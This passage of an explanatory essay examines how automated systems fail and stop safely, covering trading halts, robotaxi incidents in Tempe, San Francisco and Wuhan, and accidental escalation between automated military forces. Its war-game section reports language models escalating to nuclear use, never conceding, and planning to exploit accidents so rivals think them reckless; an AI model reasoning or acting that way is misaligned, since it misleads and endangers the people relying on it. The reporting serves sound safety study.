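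On April 7, 2025, false headlines that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause in new tariffs sent the S&P 500 from a loss of more than 4% to a gain of more than 3% within minutes, before the White House denied them. The market-wide trading halt could not have stopped the jump, because only falls trigger it. A fault at a data centre, not a runaway program, caused the most prominent trading stoppage later that year. It halted CME's markets for hours in November, as Fortune (2025) reported, and traders couldn't close positions they wanted to exit.

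Longer trading hours will test the limits further. According to the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), American exchanges proposed price bands in May 2026 for overnight trading, when there are few buyers. The bands would be 20% on each side, but at least $3 for shares that closed at $1 or more. A share that closed at $5 could therefore fall 60% overnight, to $2, without leaving its band. AI agents can trade all night, so they may be more active than people in those hours.

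Nobody yet knows how similarly AI agents behave in real markets. *Agentic Trading* (2026) notes that studies of their effect at scale are lacking, and *AI Agent Observability in Finance* found no study recording coordination between agents at different firms in a live market. Regulators could start by requiring brokers to label each order with the AI model behind it. They could then see whether a sudden sell-off came from thousands of independent decisions or from one model used in thousands of accounts.

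## Stopping driverless cars safely

A driverless car that stops on a motorway still has traffic moving around it, whereas a trading pause on an exchange stops every trader at once. Suppose the car stops in its lane just past a bend, where drivers behind can see only 100 metres ahead. A driver doing 110 kilometres an hour who takes two seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 139 metres to stop, and would hit the stationary car at nearly 80 kilometres an hour. Stopping on an empty side street would endanger almost nobody.

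A driverless car in trouble should aim for a stop that engineers call a *minimal risk condition*. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, and calls the manoeuvre that reaches it a *minimal risk manoeuvre*. A minimal risk condition is a weaker standard than a safe state, which must not lead to any harm.

The term "minimal risk condition" suggests a stricter standard than its definition requires. *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) points out that the standard engineering definition doesn't set a test for whether a particular stop is good enough. Stanford CIS (2022) separates two meanings that people often confuse: the stop that would be reasonable for this vehicle in these surroundings, whatever its software can do, and the stop that the car actually manages. A car that halts in a live lane beside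 a wide, empty shoulder has achieved only the second, so a buyer should ask which one a manufacturer means.

### Where to stop, and who decides

The easiest way for a damaged car to stop is to brake in its lane. ISO (2024) sets requirements and tests for the two simplest manoeuvres, a straight stop and a stop within the lane. A car that can no longer detect what is beside it may have no other choice, but both manoeuvres leave it as an obstacle in the road.

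Pulling over gets the car out of traffic, but it requires working steering, brakes and propulsion. The car must still be able to detect what is around it and determine that it is safe to move. It may also have to cross a cycle lane.

A car that continues slowly may reach an even better place to stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises UN guidance that lists three possible outcomes: stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, or leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. But driving two kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour takes four minutes, and for that time a faulty car is still on the move and faster traffic has to get around it.

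The car can also request help from a remote worker. Under the European rules, the worker can confirm a manoeuvre that the stationary car proposes, order the car to stop, or have it move to a better place at no more than 6 kilometres an hour, but doesn't drive it. The worker may recognise a police officer's hand signal that the software can't interpret, but the car usually stands still while it waits for an answer.

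The right way to stop depends on the fault and the road. BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives the example of a car with a minor sensor fault on a highway, which might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently. A slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might do better to halt at once. The European rules call for stopping in "the safest possible place" and normally limit planned braking to 4 m/s², which gives drivers behind some warning. At that rate, a car travelling at 110 kilometres an hour takes nearly eight seconds and 117 metres to stop.

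### A one-second delay in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while an employee behind the wheel supervised. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
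|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detects an object and classifies it as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The classification becomes "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | The object, now "other" again, is partly in the lane, and the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A "bicycle" is fully in the car's path, too close to steer around; a one-second delay begins |
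| 0.2 | The delay ends; the car starts to slow and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The supervisor takes the wheel |
| 0 | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

The car detected Herzberg early enough to stop. But each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

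Uber had added the delay to prevent false alarms. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may get hit from behind, and other vehicles had already run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times in about 18 months. The software held back its braking for one second after detecting an emergency so that it could check the hazard or the supervisor could take over.

When the delay began, the car was roughly 22 metres from Herzberg and travelling at about 43 mph. If it had braked at once at its permitted maximum of 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 17 mph. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, estimated in 2011 that the average risk of death for a pedestrian hit by a vehicle is 10% at 23 mph and 50% at 42 mph.

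However, removing the delay would not have been enough. Under another rule, if maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision, the car would slow gently and sound an alert instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. This rule would have applied because the car needed 26 metres to stop from 43 mph and had only 22 metres.

The Volvo also had a factory-fitted emergency brake, but Uber disabled it whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with the factory brake enabled. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

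That left the supervisor to respond during the second in which the software did nothing. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and had looked at it for about a third of the trip. The previous autumn, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. The alert would have given even an attentive supervisor little help, because it sounded at the end of the delay instead of the beginning.

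The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. She later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Uber removed the braking delay, let the car brake hard even when it couldn't avoid a crash, and kept Volvo's automatic emergency braking switched on. A delay to prevent false alarms can be reasonable, but its designer has to make sure another safeguard works during the delay.

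### Pulling over with a woman under the car

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the road and threw her into the path of a driverless car. The car belonged to Cruise, a robotaxi company controlled by General Motors. The car braked hard, ran her over and stopped. Then it pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

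Exponent, an engineering firm hired for the company's inquiry, found that the software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The designers had programmed the car to move out of the lane after a side impact. This is usually sensible after a scrape between two cars, but it is safe only if nobody is under the car.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they respond to such collisions. After any crash that might involve a person, a car should stay where it is until someone has looked underneath. It will sometimes block a road unnecessarily, but that is usually much less harmful than driving with a person trapped under the car.

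The European rules of 2022, which the Commission has since amended, did not clearly prohibit what the Cruise car did. They required a car to aim to stop after an accident and perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, and pulling over is such a manoeuvre. The car could not resume normal driving until its own checks or an operator had confirmed it was in a safe condition, but a car that has misclassified a collision may pass its own checks.

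Cruise's handling of the aftermath hurt the company more than the software fault did. Its staff met officials the next day and tried to show them the full video without mentioning the dragging, and poor internet connections seem to have kept some officials from seeing it. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. The company stopped driverless operations nationwide, its chief executive resigned, and it cut about a quarter of its staff. It later paid a $1.5 million civil penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

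### When every car asks for help at once

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo, a robotaxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in these requests created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

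*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo's account did not include the number of stopped cars. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have had trouble reaching a worker.

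An example with invented numbers shows how a small team gets overloaded. Suppose ten workers look after 800 cars and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the team can answer 1,200 requests an hour. On an ordinary day, each car sends one request every two hours, which makes 400 an hour, and hardly any car waits. During a power cut, each moving car sends four requests an hour, which makes 3,200, and a queue forms.

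The queue stops growing only because waiting cars don't make new requests. It levels off when 300 cars are still moving and together make 1,200 requests an hour. The other 500 stand in the street for about 25 minutes each. Adding five workers would reduce the number of standing cars to 350, while halving how often each moving car makes a request would reduce it to 200. If each moving car made only one request an hour, the queue would almost disappear.

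The real problem is probably worse, because stalled cars block one another. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were stuck behind other robotaxis, so a worker may have to free one car before another can move. Freeing them in the right order is difficult if the remote system treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo paused its service, told its cars to park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It promised better emergency planning and began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions with less hesitation. This information should reduce the number of requests, which matters most in the example above. But Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, and a car that requests fewer of them relies more on its own software at dark junctions. The company could also take cars off the road when the average wait for an answer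 passes, say, 30 seconds, much as an exchange halts trading before prices collapse.

Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argued that regulators should now demand proof that the companies can handle an earthquake, which could cut power and phone links at the same time, while ambulances need the streets the cars are on.

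### A hundred cars stop in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on March 31, 2026, robotaxis run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, began stopping on roads across Wuhan, according to Caixin Global (2026). Reuters (2026) reported that a traffic police officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more. Baidu had over 1,000 cars in the city by late 2024, so most of its fleet may have kept running.

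Some cars stopped on elevated roads and trapped passengers for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026). The doors opened, but some passengers didn't want to step out into fast traffic. One passenger said the emergency button put him through to an agent within seconds. Another said the system cut off his emergency calls and that he phoned customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. Police reported no injuries, though Caixin mentions minor collisions.

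The police blamed a "system failure". According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news commentary, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered a minimal risk strategy that stopped them where they were. Neither Baidu nor the government has confirmed this. If it is right, each car may have done what its designers intended, and the stoppage came from a common-mode failure in a service they all shared. A car with working sensors and brakes could have driven to the next exit or lay-by without the cloud.

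Baidu suspended its service in Wuhan on April 1, and the authorities stopped issuing new robotaxi permits nationwide while they reviewed the industry's safety. They finished the review in late June and gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). By early August, passengers could book cars again in three districts, mostly away from the crowded centre. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that, as of September, Baidu had not published the cause or its repairs. Other companies therefore can't check whether their cars share the fault.

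Waymo had trouble again on July 4, 2026, when dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and had to wait for tow trucks, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. A car can't leave the road with a flat battery, so its plan for doing so needs a reserve of charge that it may not use to carry passengers.

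Two weeks earlier, Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 cars for the opposite fault, after several drove past ramp closures into construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Making a car more likely to keep going at a dark signal could make this kind of error more common, so engineers need to test both behaviors together.

### Weighing stoppages against crashes

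Driverless cars nevertheless seem to crash much less than people do, at least in the cities where Waymo operates. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues, mostly Waymo employees, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. An earlier study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo found two liability claims for injuries over 25.3 million miles, where human drivers would have had about 26.

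Two kinds of record therefore support the same conclusion, and the differences are too large for chance to explain easily. But Waymo took part in both studies. Police records miss many minor human crashes, so researchers have to estimate how many, and they cannot match roads, weather and times of day perfectly. The comparison group also includes drunk and sleepy drivers, so a car can do better than the average and still do worse than a sober, attentive driver.

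Deaths are too rare to compare driverless cars reliably with human drivers. Baidu's cars had driven more than 240 million kilometres without a driver by mid-2026. Even if none had killed anyone, the 3/*n* rule from the testing of weapon locks would show only that they cause fewer than about 1.25 deaths per 100 million kilometres, and the rate on American roads is roughly 0.75. In November 2026 Baidu's chief executive put Apollo Go's safety record at about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). To check such a figure, a regulator would need to know which crashes Baidu counted and which drivers it used for comparison.

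Suppose a fleet of 1,000 driverless cars covers 60 million miles a year, and human drivers on the same routes would have 240 crashes that injure someone. If the fleet has 80% fewer, it prevents 192 such crashes a year. A yearly stoppage like the one in Wuhan would have to cause about 190 injury crashes each time to cancel that benefit, and the Wuhan police reported no injuries. On these numbers, it would be a mistake to take the cars off the road because they sometimes stop and block traffic.

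The crash rate leaves out part of the harm, because an ambulance stuck behind a row of robotaxis doesn't count as a crash. The benefit also comes a little every day, while the worst stoppage may come during an earthquake, and there is no experience of that yet. Companies can reduce that risk and keep the everyday benefit, so the good record doesn't justify tolerating it.

### What regulators require

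The European rules require a car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the limits of the conditions it was designed for, or when a failure prevents it from driving. It may set off again only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre is gone. If the design relies on remote workers, passengers must be able to call one, and the worker must be able to see inside and around the car.

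In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless cars. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), a car must drive at least as well as a competent human, and manufacturers must have their safety management audited, monitor cars in service and record safety data. The rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which is a more accurate term. In April the engineering society SAE's *ADS* (2026) had pointed out a gap in the draft rules. Manufacturers had to report a car that failed to reach this condition, but not one that reached it in an unsafe place, so a robotaxi parked across a lane on a flyover would have counted as a success.

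China has gone further in addressing the apparent cause of the Wuhan stoppage. The draft of its mandatory standard submitted for approval in June required a car to handle a lost or unstable connection without relying on remote help. The final standard specifies when a car must begin its minimal risk strategy and how it must carry out that strategy, and is due to take effect on July 1, 2027, according to 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026).

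American federal rules are looser. In July 2026, the US regulator invited comments on updating its voluntary guidance for automated driving (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The United States supported the UN rules but can decline to adopt them if it explains why (NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation*, 2026).

California has dealt with fleets more directly. Under a state law that applies from July 2026, emergency officials can mark an area on the map, and a company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. This would help at a fire if the cars can still receive the instruction. To find out what happens when they can't, a regulator could have a company cut the link to a hundred cars on closed roads, and could then time how long the cars take to clear the lanes.

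## Preventing accidental war between automated forces

No one can order two rival navies to stand down the way California's emergency officials can order every robotaxi company to clear a street. If the navies' drones start shooting at each other by mistake, each navy can stop only its own. Writers on military AI use the term *flash war* for fighting that starts or escalates through interacting automated systems faster than leaders can intervene. No flash war has happened yet, so the case for worrying about one rests on reasoning, a history of false alarms, and games.

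A drone that fires two seconds after detecting an attack will usually beat one that waits for a person's approval, so a navy has a reason to automate even if it badly wants to avoid a war. Jamming is another reason, because it can cut drones off from the people who would give that approval. CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), by the retired submarine commander Thomas Shugart, predicts that China and the United States would attack each other's communications in any war between them.

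Each navy can test its drones against one another and against its best guess at the enemy's, but not against the enemy's real software, because neither side will show its rival how to defeat it. The first real test of the two fleets together therefore comes when they meet. Even if each program does what its designers intended, the two may fight a battle that nobody ordered, much as trading programs deepened the 2010 flash crash. Leaders may have to respond knowing only that the other side is shooting.

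### Two patrols and a flash of sunlight

Suppose Blue and Red each keep twelve armed drones over a disputed strait, each carrying two missiles. Both navies have programmed their fleets to fire two missiles for every enemy launch they detect, and each round of replies takes five seconds. Then a Blue drone's software mistakes sunlight on a Red drone's wing for a launch.

| Time | What happens | Missiles fired so far |
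|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Blue fires two missiles in reply to the sunlight | 2 |
| 5 seconds | Red fires four | 6 |
| 10 seconds | Blue fires eight | 14 |
| 15 seconds | Red fires sixteen | 30 |
| 20 seconds | Blue fires its last fourteen | 44 |
| 25 seconds | Red fires its last four | 48 |
| 80 seconds | The first operator's order to halt takes effect | 48 |
| 5 minutes | Each government hears that the other side fired first | 48 |
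| 3 days | Blue's engineers find the sunlight in their recordings | 48 |

(The table ignores drones shot down with missiles still on board. The 80 seconds are the response time of the launcher supervisor described earlier.)

Let *a* be the number of missiles Blue fires for each Red launch it detects, and *b* the number Red fires for each Blue launch. If *ab* is below 1, the shooting dies out, and one false detection by Blue leads on average to

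*a*(1 + *b*) / (1 − *ab*)

missiles in all. Here *a* and *b* are both 2, so *ab* is 4 and the shooting grows until the missiles run out. A navy that tests its drones alone learns *a* but not *b*, so it can't tell which of these outcomes to expect.

Both governments receive honest reports. Blue's log shows a Red launch at the start, and Red's shows two Blue missiles in the air. Suppose Red's missile boats are tied up in port. As CNAS points out, a smaller navy that fires a surprise salvo can become the larger one within minutes. If Red's leaders think Blue has begun such an attack, they won't want to wait for the engineers. If the boats were dispersed at sea, they could probably wait three days, since nobody has died. Governments hurry when they could lose forces they need by waiting, not because drones are fast, so the danger depends on where a navy keeps its ships as well as on its software.

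### Nobody can call a time-out

An exchange can pause trading because every trader has agreed to its rules. Scharre notes, as he also does in *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), that war has no arbiter to call a time-out. Blue and Red could in theory agree to obey a hold-fire signal from a neutral country. But each would have to let an outsider switch off its weapons, and an enemy who forged the signal could disable those weapons before attacking.

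Each side also has a reason not to stop first. If Blue halts its drones after ten seconds and Red's carry on, Red can fire its next sixteen missiles without return fire. Blue can't see whether Red has halted too, because the change happens inside Red's software. Both would rather stop together than empty their magazines, but they can't arrange that in ten seconds. Unlike extreme trades, which a financial exchange can cancel afterward, a sinking is permanent.

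One safeguard from financial markets does carry over to automated weapons, because a military can adopt it without a rival's consent. A navy can cap the number of shots its weapons fire without approval, just as a trading firm can limit its losses.

### False attacks on American screens

The longest record of machines wrongly reporting an attack comes from nuclear early warning. On November 9, 1979, screens at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missiles, showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes Robert Gates, later defense secretary, on what followed. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told at three in the morning that 250 missiles were incoming, and in a second call that there were 2,200. He was convinced that the United States had to hit back, but a minute before he meant to call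 the president, he was told in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches.

By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's emergency command aircraft had left without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, it took six minutes to find that satellite data did not confirm the attack.

Officials told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many accounts still repeat this. The National Security Archive calls this explanation a distortion, because software simulating an attack for a computer test had somehow reached the live display. After months of tests, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. His plan for a separate test facility was sensible because it would keep simulated attacks off the live screens whatever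 the cause.

A faulty 46-cent chip caused the next alarms. NORAD tested its lines to other command posts by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to 2s. At about 2:26 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines.

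*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) explains how staff recognised the error within minutes. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed between command posts. An airborne command post in the Pacific still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the alert procedure was still running. Three days later NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

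The two senators concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These views can both be right, because starting a bomber's engines is far short of dropping a bomb, but an enemy may see it and respond. Journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might react to the American alert and set off a chain reaction. A defence official could only say he hoped that the Soviet safeguards were as good as his own.

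Hart and Goldwater counted 147 conferences held over 18 months, or about 98 a year, to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America. A program that judged 999 in 1,000 such cases correctly would still make a mistake about once a decade, which would be far too often if it could launch missiles itself.

### Petrov's five missiles

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. Tensions were high, and Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) note in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report an attack to his superiors. Instead, he correctly reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected off clouds.

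According to Physics Today, Petrov reasoned mainly that the United States would begin a war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and ground radar later showed nothing unusual. The Soviet Union had built its forces to absorb an attack and retaliate afterward, so a report from Petrov might not have led to a launch, and the common claim that he saved the world goes too far.

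A machine could have done some of what these people did. After June 1980, Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with data straight from the sensors before alerting the bombers. A program could make that comparison in a fraction of a second. Petrov's main reason for doubting the alarm is harder to automate, because somebody would have had to foresee a report of exactly five missiles and write a rule for it.

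Newer software could also make errors harder to spot. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) points out that people don't normally know how an AI system reaches its conclusions. The random 2s of 1980 looked like nonsense. If an AI system had turned them into a fluent summary of a submarine attack, the staff might have taken longer to doubt it.

All these people also had time. A missile launched from the Soviet Union took about half an hour to arrive, though one fired from a submarine could take far less. A month before the November alarm, a radar mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The officer who took the call wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). Even he had about ten times as long as the drones over the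 strait take to use up their missiles.

### War games with automated forces

In 2020 the research organisation RAND published *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a study built around a war game in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems. Players chose how much autonomy to give their systems, and some settings signalled resolve. The speed of the systems then led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

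The more worrying finding is that governments may use autonomy as a signal. A government that wants to look determined in a crisis may switch its drones to automatic fire because this makes them harder to hold back. If its rival does the same, both will have removed human control over firing when the danger is greatest.

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of imaginary countries in war games and found that most models escalated, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to nuclear use. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US–China crisis, though the models in both studies are now old.

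Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 simulated nuclear crises between pairs of models drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They moved at the same time, so neither could see the other's action before choosing its own. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

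In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield. Eight of the available actions were concessions, but no model ever chose one, even when it was losing. The other side de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its appearances in open-ended games and in all of its appearances in games with a deadline. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios may have contributed to the difference. Still, a buyer who tested the model only in open-ended crises would have considered it cautious.

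The games also included accidents, in which the simulation occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one. Only the side that had the accident knew about it. Accidents happened in 86% of the games. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose a severe step short of all-out nuclear war, and an accident turned it into all-out war. In their written reasoning, models sometimes planned to exploit their own accidents, for example by letting the rival think they were reckless. Like Blue and Red, the simulated leaders saw what the other side did but couldn't tell whether it was intentional.

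### When the model only gives advice

A language model is more likely to advise a government than to command its forces. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. They varied the country the model was advising and sometimes added sentences that made the threat sound more serious. They ran every prompt five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

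In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended only threats. Gemini recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear threats or use most often when the country was North Korea. All five runs of a prompt gave the same answer only 43% of the time, so an official who consults such a model once may get advice it would not give again.

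The gap between this result and Payne's 95% is smaller than it looks. His games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides made some 31 decisions per game. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 47% of games would include it. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting, since Payne's models had an opponent to beat and the losing side could see defeat approaching.

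Games like these can reveal a path to war that planners have overlooked, such as an accident that only one side knows about, but they can't show how often real governments would follow it. A president has a family in the capital to worry about, and can stall, telephone an ally or ask for better evidence. An article in War on the Rocks describes Payne's study as more careful than the headlines about it. Some readers took the study as proof that AI in military systems will necessarily open new routes to escalation, and others as proof that AI could now run war games cheaply on a large scale. The article argues that both groups misunderstand what war games are.

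According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the balance of AI capabilities between two rivals is unlikely to change how much risk of escalation they see. This is reassuring if their perception is accurate, but if automation does raise the risk and leaders don't notice, they will take too little care.

### Reasons to doubt that it will happen

Few major wars have begun by accident, as CNAS accepts. Many historians now think that Germany wanted a war and found an opportunity to start one in the summer of 1914. One of the better examples of accidental war is the Gulf of Tonkin incident of August 1964, when bad weather and false radar returns led American ships to report a torpedo attack that seems never to have happened. The United States bombed North Vietnam in response. But Washington was already considering deeper involvement, so the false report made the war easier to start but was not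 its only cause.

This is the strongest reason for doubt, but the record covers a period in which people almost always decided whether to fire first. The record is also too short to be reassuring. By the 3/*n* rule, 80 years without an accidental nuclear war rule out only rates above about one war every 27 years, and that rate would be unacceptable.

Leaders can also choose to overlook an incident, which works best when automated systems haven't already escalated it. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a missile that landed in Pakistan. Pakistan protested but didn't shoot back, and India admitted the mistake two days later. The incident was over before anyone had to respond. Restraint would have been harder for Pakistan if its own batteries had automatically fired at the launch site and India's had fired back.

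Governments may tolerate the loss of a drone more readily than the loss of a crew. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump approved strikes and then called them off, saying that the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. But a drone can still fire at a ship with 300 people aboard, and governments may take more risks when they stand to lose only a drone. CNA's *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* found that unmanned systems can make deliberate escalation more likely, because using them puts no crew at risk. They can also make inadvertent escalation more likely, partly because navies have no settled habits for dealing with them. If each incident were only a third as likely to cause a crisis but there were four times as many incidents, the overall risk would rise by a third.

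Machines may also make fewer mistakes than tired crews, as the Vincennes and Gettysburg cases suggest. This is a good argument for automating the watch, but the danger also depends on how far each mistake escalates. Suppose human crews mistakenly fire ten times a year and each mistake draws one shot in reply, for a total of twenty missiles. If automated fleets made only one mistake a year but answered every shot with two, they would fire all 48 missiles in a single battle.

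Given these objections, any particular incident is unlikely to lead to a war, but the danger remains where automatic fire, vulnerable forces and an existing crisis coincide. Governments can try to prevent that combination.

### What governments have accepted

| Measure | Who has accepted it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, each in some form | Doesn't include Israel or North Korea |
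| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command systems (2025) | 118 states voted for it | No nuclear-armed state did |
| Agreement on urgent messages about nuclear incidents (1976) | The United States and the Soviet Union | The receiver may not believe the message |
| Incidents at Sea agreement (1972) | The United States and the Soviet Union | Written for crewed ships and aircraft |
| Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea (2014) | Pacific navies, including those of the United States and China | Mentions uncrewed aircraft, but not full autonomy |

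No treaty limits automatic return fire between rival fleets, and the Geneva talks have not yet settled whether their rules will be binding.

Governments that have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions can still automate much of what happens before a decision. False data can then mislead the human in the loop. In 1979, it convinced US National Security Adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski that his country had to strike back. Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that many experts, including former officers, fear that careless use of AI could "poison" nuclear decisions with false or corrupted data.

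The UN resolution of December 2025 went further than the pledges. It asked for human control and oversight of the whole nuclear command and communications system, including any AI in it. The vote was 118 in favour and 9 against, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, notes that the other nuclear-armed states abstained. They may want to remain free to automate their warning systems, which a pledge about the final decision doesn't restrict.

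"Human control" can also describe very different arrangements. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, developed in the 1980s, was meant to work after an attack had killed the leadership. If the system detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leaders, a few officers in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. A very isolated human would have made the decision. A pledge of human control would be more useful if it specified what the human must know before deciding to fire, for instance that two different kinds of sensor had detected an attack. But an enemy who destroyed one kind of sensor might then delay a justified response.

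**Automatic return fire.** Blue can make the battle over the strait much less likely without Red's agreement. Suppose it reprograms its drones to fire an average of one missile for every four launches they detect, while Red's still fire two for every launch. Then *ab* falls from 4 to 0.5, and a false detection by Blue leads to an average of 1.5 missiles being fired instead of 48. The drawback is that when Red makes the false detection, it fires an average of four missiles while Blue fires one. Losing a few more drones seems acceptable to avoid a war, but not if the missiles are aimed at a crewed ship.

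A ship could use its automatic defence only against incoming missiles and let a person decide whether to attack the launcher. The designers would have to make sure that the other side's sensors didn't mistake the interceptors for an attack. CNAS warns that a rival may provoke a drone to learn how it reacts, so a navy shouldn't publish its exact settings. It expects navies to drop such limits once a large war begins. The limits would still be useful if they prevented an accident from starting one.

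A hotline call can't stop a battle that lasts 25 seconds, but it might prevent the next one. Scharre says that in 1983 Soviet leaders could have asked Washington whether it had fired its missiles, but might not have believed the answer. Washington would have denied it whether or not it had attacked. Blue can be more convincing if it orders its remaining drones home while Red tracks them on radar, and hands over the recording of the sunlight.

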